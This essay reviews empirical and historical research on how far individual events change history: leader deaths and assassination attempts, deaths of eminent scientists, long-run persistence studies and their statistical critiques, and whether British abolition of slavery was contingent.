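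The period is also short. Five years of growth at an extra 1.5 percentage points a year would leave a country about 8 per cent richer. The leader's effect on income would be permanent if the country stayed that far ahead, but would fade if other countries caught up. Jones and Olken got similar results when they compared three or seven years on each side of a death, but even seven years is too short to distinguish between these possibilities.

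Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, developed another test, which compares the differences between leaders with those that chance alone would produce. They also found significant effects of political leaders, particularly outside democracies. *Leader Value Added*, by contrast, estimates individual leaders' contributions to growth and finds that few are statistically significant, and that autocrats are no more likely than democratic leaders to have a significant effect. It also finds that average growth during a leader's time in office is largely useless as a guide to that leader's contribution.

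These results are compatible, because we can have good evidence that leaders matter without being able to say which ones did. Annual growth in the countries Jones and Olken studied had a standard deviation of about 6 points. If the years are independent, chance alone gives the gap between two five-year averages a standard deviation of 3.8 points, which would usually hide the effect of a leader who changed growth by 1.5 points. Across 57 deaths, the extra variation from leaders can still be detectable.

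### Assassins who missed

In November 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. Jones and Olken use such near misses in *Hit or Miss?* (2009), which covers 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which killed the leader. The decision to attack a leader may depend on the state of the country, but once an attacker fires a gun or sets off a bomb, luck plays a large part in whether the leader dies.

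Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed, and the effect on institutions was still visible ten years later. Assassinating democratic leaders had no comparable effect. The results for war were weaker and more mixed.

This study compares successful assassination attempts with failed ones, but a failed attempt may also change history if the surviving autocrat responds with a crackdown. Suppose a country has an 8 per cent chance of becoming democratic if nobody attacks its ruler, 3 per cent after a failed attempt and 16 per cent after a successful one. The study would find a difference of 13 percentage points, but the assassination would have raised the chance by only 8 points compared with no attempt. Jones and Olken recognise this problem, which matters a great deal when estimating the effect of trying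 to kill a ruler, since most attempts fail.

Ten years is a long time for this kind of study, but many new democracies have collapsed after more than a decade. We would also need to know how often the countries whose autocrats survived became democratic later anyway.

### Deaths of eminent scientists

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) used the early deaths of 112 eminent academic life scientists to study their influence on their collaborators' work. After the deaths, the collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and didn't recover. This suggests that the scientists had been providing something their collaborators couldn't easily replace.

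*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) follows the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compares them with similar subfields whose stars lived. The stars' collaborators published much less in the subfield after the death, but outsiders, who had never worked with the star, published 8 or 9 per cent more. Within about five years, this increase had offset the collaborators' decline. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

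The death therefore made little difference to the number of papers after a few years, but it considerably changed who wrote them and which ideas they used. From the first study alone, we might have concluded that the death was simply a loss to science.

A scientist's death, like a leader's, removes only the rest of a career, and newcomers could still use everything the scientist had already discovered. These studies therefore can't show whether somebody else would have made those discoveries. Work on simultaneous discovery provides better evidence on that question. Citations over a decade or two also can't show whether a field eventually reaches the same knowledge by another route.

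### Events from centuries ago

Economists look for effects that last for centuries by comparing places that an old event affected to different degrees. *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (Nunn, 2008) estimates how many people slave traders took from each of 52 African countries between 1400 and 1900. Countries that lost more people relative to their size were poorer in 2000. They don't seem to have been poorer to begin with, since the trade took many people from parts of the continent that had been more densely populated and prosperous. Nunn also estimated the effect using each country's distance from the places that bought slaves, because distance influenced how many people a country lost but shouldn't otherwise have made it poorer.

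Nunn later calculated that 72 per cent of the income gap between Africa and the rest of the world would not exist if the slave trades had never happened. This is an explicit counterfactual difference over several centuries, but it requires extrapolating well beyond the data. Nunn compared countries that lost more people with those that lost fewer, all in a world with slave trades. Without the slave trades, the economy of the Americas would also have been different, and perhaps Europe's too. Comparisons between African countries can't detect an effect that was the same for all of them.

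Morgan Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) raises a more basic objection to this kind of research. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so two unrelated features can be correlated across places by chance. If 52 countries were independent, a correlation of 0.27 between two features would be statistically significant. But if they fell into five regions whose members were nearly identical, there would effectively be only five observations, and the correlation would have to reach 0.88 to be significant.

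Kelly tested 27 studies from leading journals by replacing the historical variable with artificial noise that varied smoothly across the map. In most of the studies, the noise often explained the modern outcome better than the real variable did. He also replaced the modern outcome with noise and found that the historical variable could still appear to explain it. Conley and Kelly's later version, published in 2025, recommends removing broad geographical trends and treating large groups of neighbouring places as the units of evidence.

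Some studies are better protected against this criticism than others. Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, found that people from ethnic groups that lost more members to the trade trust others less today. They could compare people who now live in the same place but whose ancestors came from different places. They also found that people further from the coast were more trusting in Africa but not in Asia, as we would expect if the slave trade explained the pattern. Noise could still produce one such result, but it is less likely to produce several.

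Researchers can also compare places on either side of an old boundary. Between 1573 and 1812, Spain forced communities in part of what is now Peru and Bolivia to send men to work in its mines. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, estimates that households just inside the boundary consume about 25 per cent less today than those just outside it. The area just outside is a more convincing guide to what would have happened without the forced labour than a distant country would be, as long as the two sides were alike before the Spanish drew the line.

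Even a real effect of this sort is a poor basis for estimating how long effects usually last, because economists tend to look for traces of dramatic events and may be more likely to publish when they find them. Voigtländer and Voth (2012) found in *Persecution Perpetuated* that German towns that attacked their Jewish residents during the Black Death were more antisemitic in the 1920s and 1930s, nearly 600 years later. But the connection was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration. How quickly an effect fades may therefore depend on what happens to a place afterwards, which nobody in 1350 could have forecast.

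### Would slavery have ended anyway?

Most large events have no comparison group, such as a town just across a boundary, so historians have to argue for what would have happened without the event. This can be difficult, as with the abolition of slavery. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law ending slavery in most of its colonies in 1833. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition was a contingent change in moral values and that slavery might otherwise have lasted much longer.

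He relies heavily on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006). Brown points out that many people in Britain disliked slavery long before anyone organised a campaign against it. He argues that they began to act in the 1780s because the American Revolution changed what opposition to slavery could achieve. Each side had accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and after losing the war, Britons could use the cause to restore their country's moral reputation. Quakers and evangelical Anglicans had their own reasons for joining. Brown concludes that the British movement was in important respects an accident, and might easily never have existed.

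In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams explained abolition economically, arguing that the sugar colonies were in decline after American independence and that industrialists no longer wanted to protect them. If so, the campaigners were helping to end a system that would have ended soon anyway. In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher disputed this decline with evidence that the British slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the slave trade. Abolition was also expensive, as the government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of its annual spending.

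This evidence is a strong argument against the view that Britain abandoned slavery because it had stopped being profitable, but it doesn't rule out slower economic causes. In *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), the historian Ian Morris discusses energy technology as a key driver of human values. If he is right, industrial societies might have turned against slavery eventually, even without the British campaign. MacAskill's best reply is that industrial economies can use forced labour too, as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union did on an enormous scale. He also notes that the Netherlands was rich and commercial but never had a comparable abolition movement.

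Other governments acted at about the same time. Pennsylvania passed a gradual emancipation law in 1780, Denmark announced a ban on its slave trade in 1792, and France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, after a revolt by enslaved people in what is now Haiti. The similar timing might suggest a common cause, as with simultaneous inventions, but these weren't independent trials, because abolitionists read each other's work and governments watched each other. Not every change was permanent, either. Napoleon restored slavery in 1802.

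Brown's evidence seems to me less decisive than MacAskill needs.

It supports the claim that this campaign, in this decade, might not have happened. In MacAskill's framework, however, contingency is the share of a feature's duration that depends on the event. The table uses assumed durations of either 1,000 or a million years for the prohibition of slavery.

| Without the British campaign, abolition comes | Contingency if it lasts 1,000 years | Contingency if it lasts a million years |
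|---|---|---|
| 30 years later | 0.03 | 0.00003 |
| 200 years later | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| Never | 1 | 1 |

A historian could call abolition highly contingent in all three rows. Its effect on the very long run depends almost entirely on the probability of the last row, and the events of the 1780s provide little evidence about that. The campaign would still be important if that probability were low. Britain's colonies held about 800,000 enslaved people in 1833, so even a 30-year delay would have meant roughly 24 million more years of life in slavery.

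### How fragile is history?

In *How fragile was history?*, Lewis (2018) asks whether small changes in the past would usually have had dramatic effects. Like Greaves, he starts with how easily a small delay changes who is born. He thinks it plausible that none of us would exist if Genghis Khan's parents had waited until the next morning to conceive.

A commenter on the post objected that important traits are highly heritable, so the replacement child might behave much like the original. Lewis replied that siblings differ a great deal, and that the replacement would be the opposite sex about half the time. Another commenter thought the comparison with siblings overstates the difference, since siblings also grow up in different circumstances. Jones and Olken's results suggest that replacing one person with another could matter even if the two differ only moderately. An autocrat's successor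 usually comes from the same country and often from the same ruling group, yet the change of leader can still affect economic growth.

Lewis thinks the broad outline of history is much less fragile than the identity of each person. A one-sentence summary might mention only that humans spent most of their existence as hunter-gatherers, then took up farming and later industrialised. Between these extremes, fragility may depend on the subject. Someone else would have discovered relativity if Einstein had never lived, but nobody except Dostoevsky would have written *The Brothers Karamazov*. Lewis suspects political ideas fall in between, and that the major religions would have been substantially different without their founders.

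Someone trying to improve the distant future needs history to be flexible enough that their actions can change it, but stable enough that they can predict which way. Lewis suggests that politics might be too chaotic to steer while technology is not, or the reverse, and thinks careful study could help settle this.

Another commenter suggested looking for attractors, states that many different histories lead to. Small events make no lasting difference near the middle of a strong attractor, but on the border between two, one could decide where a society ends up. If Williams was right about slavery, Britain in the 1780s was already well inside the attractor that led to abolition, whereas on Brown's account it was close to the border, and a few dozen campaigners may have been enough to move it across.
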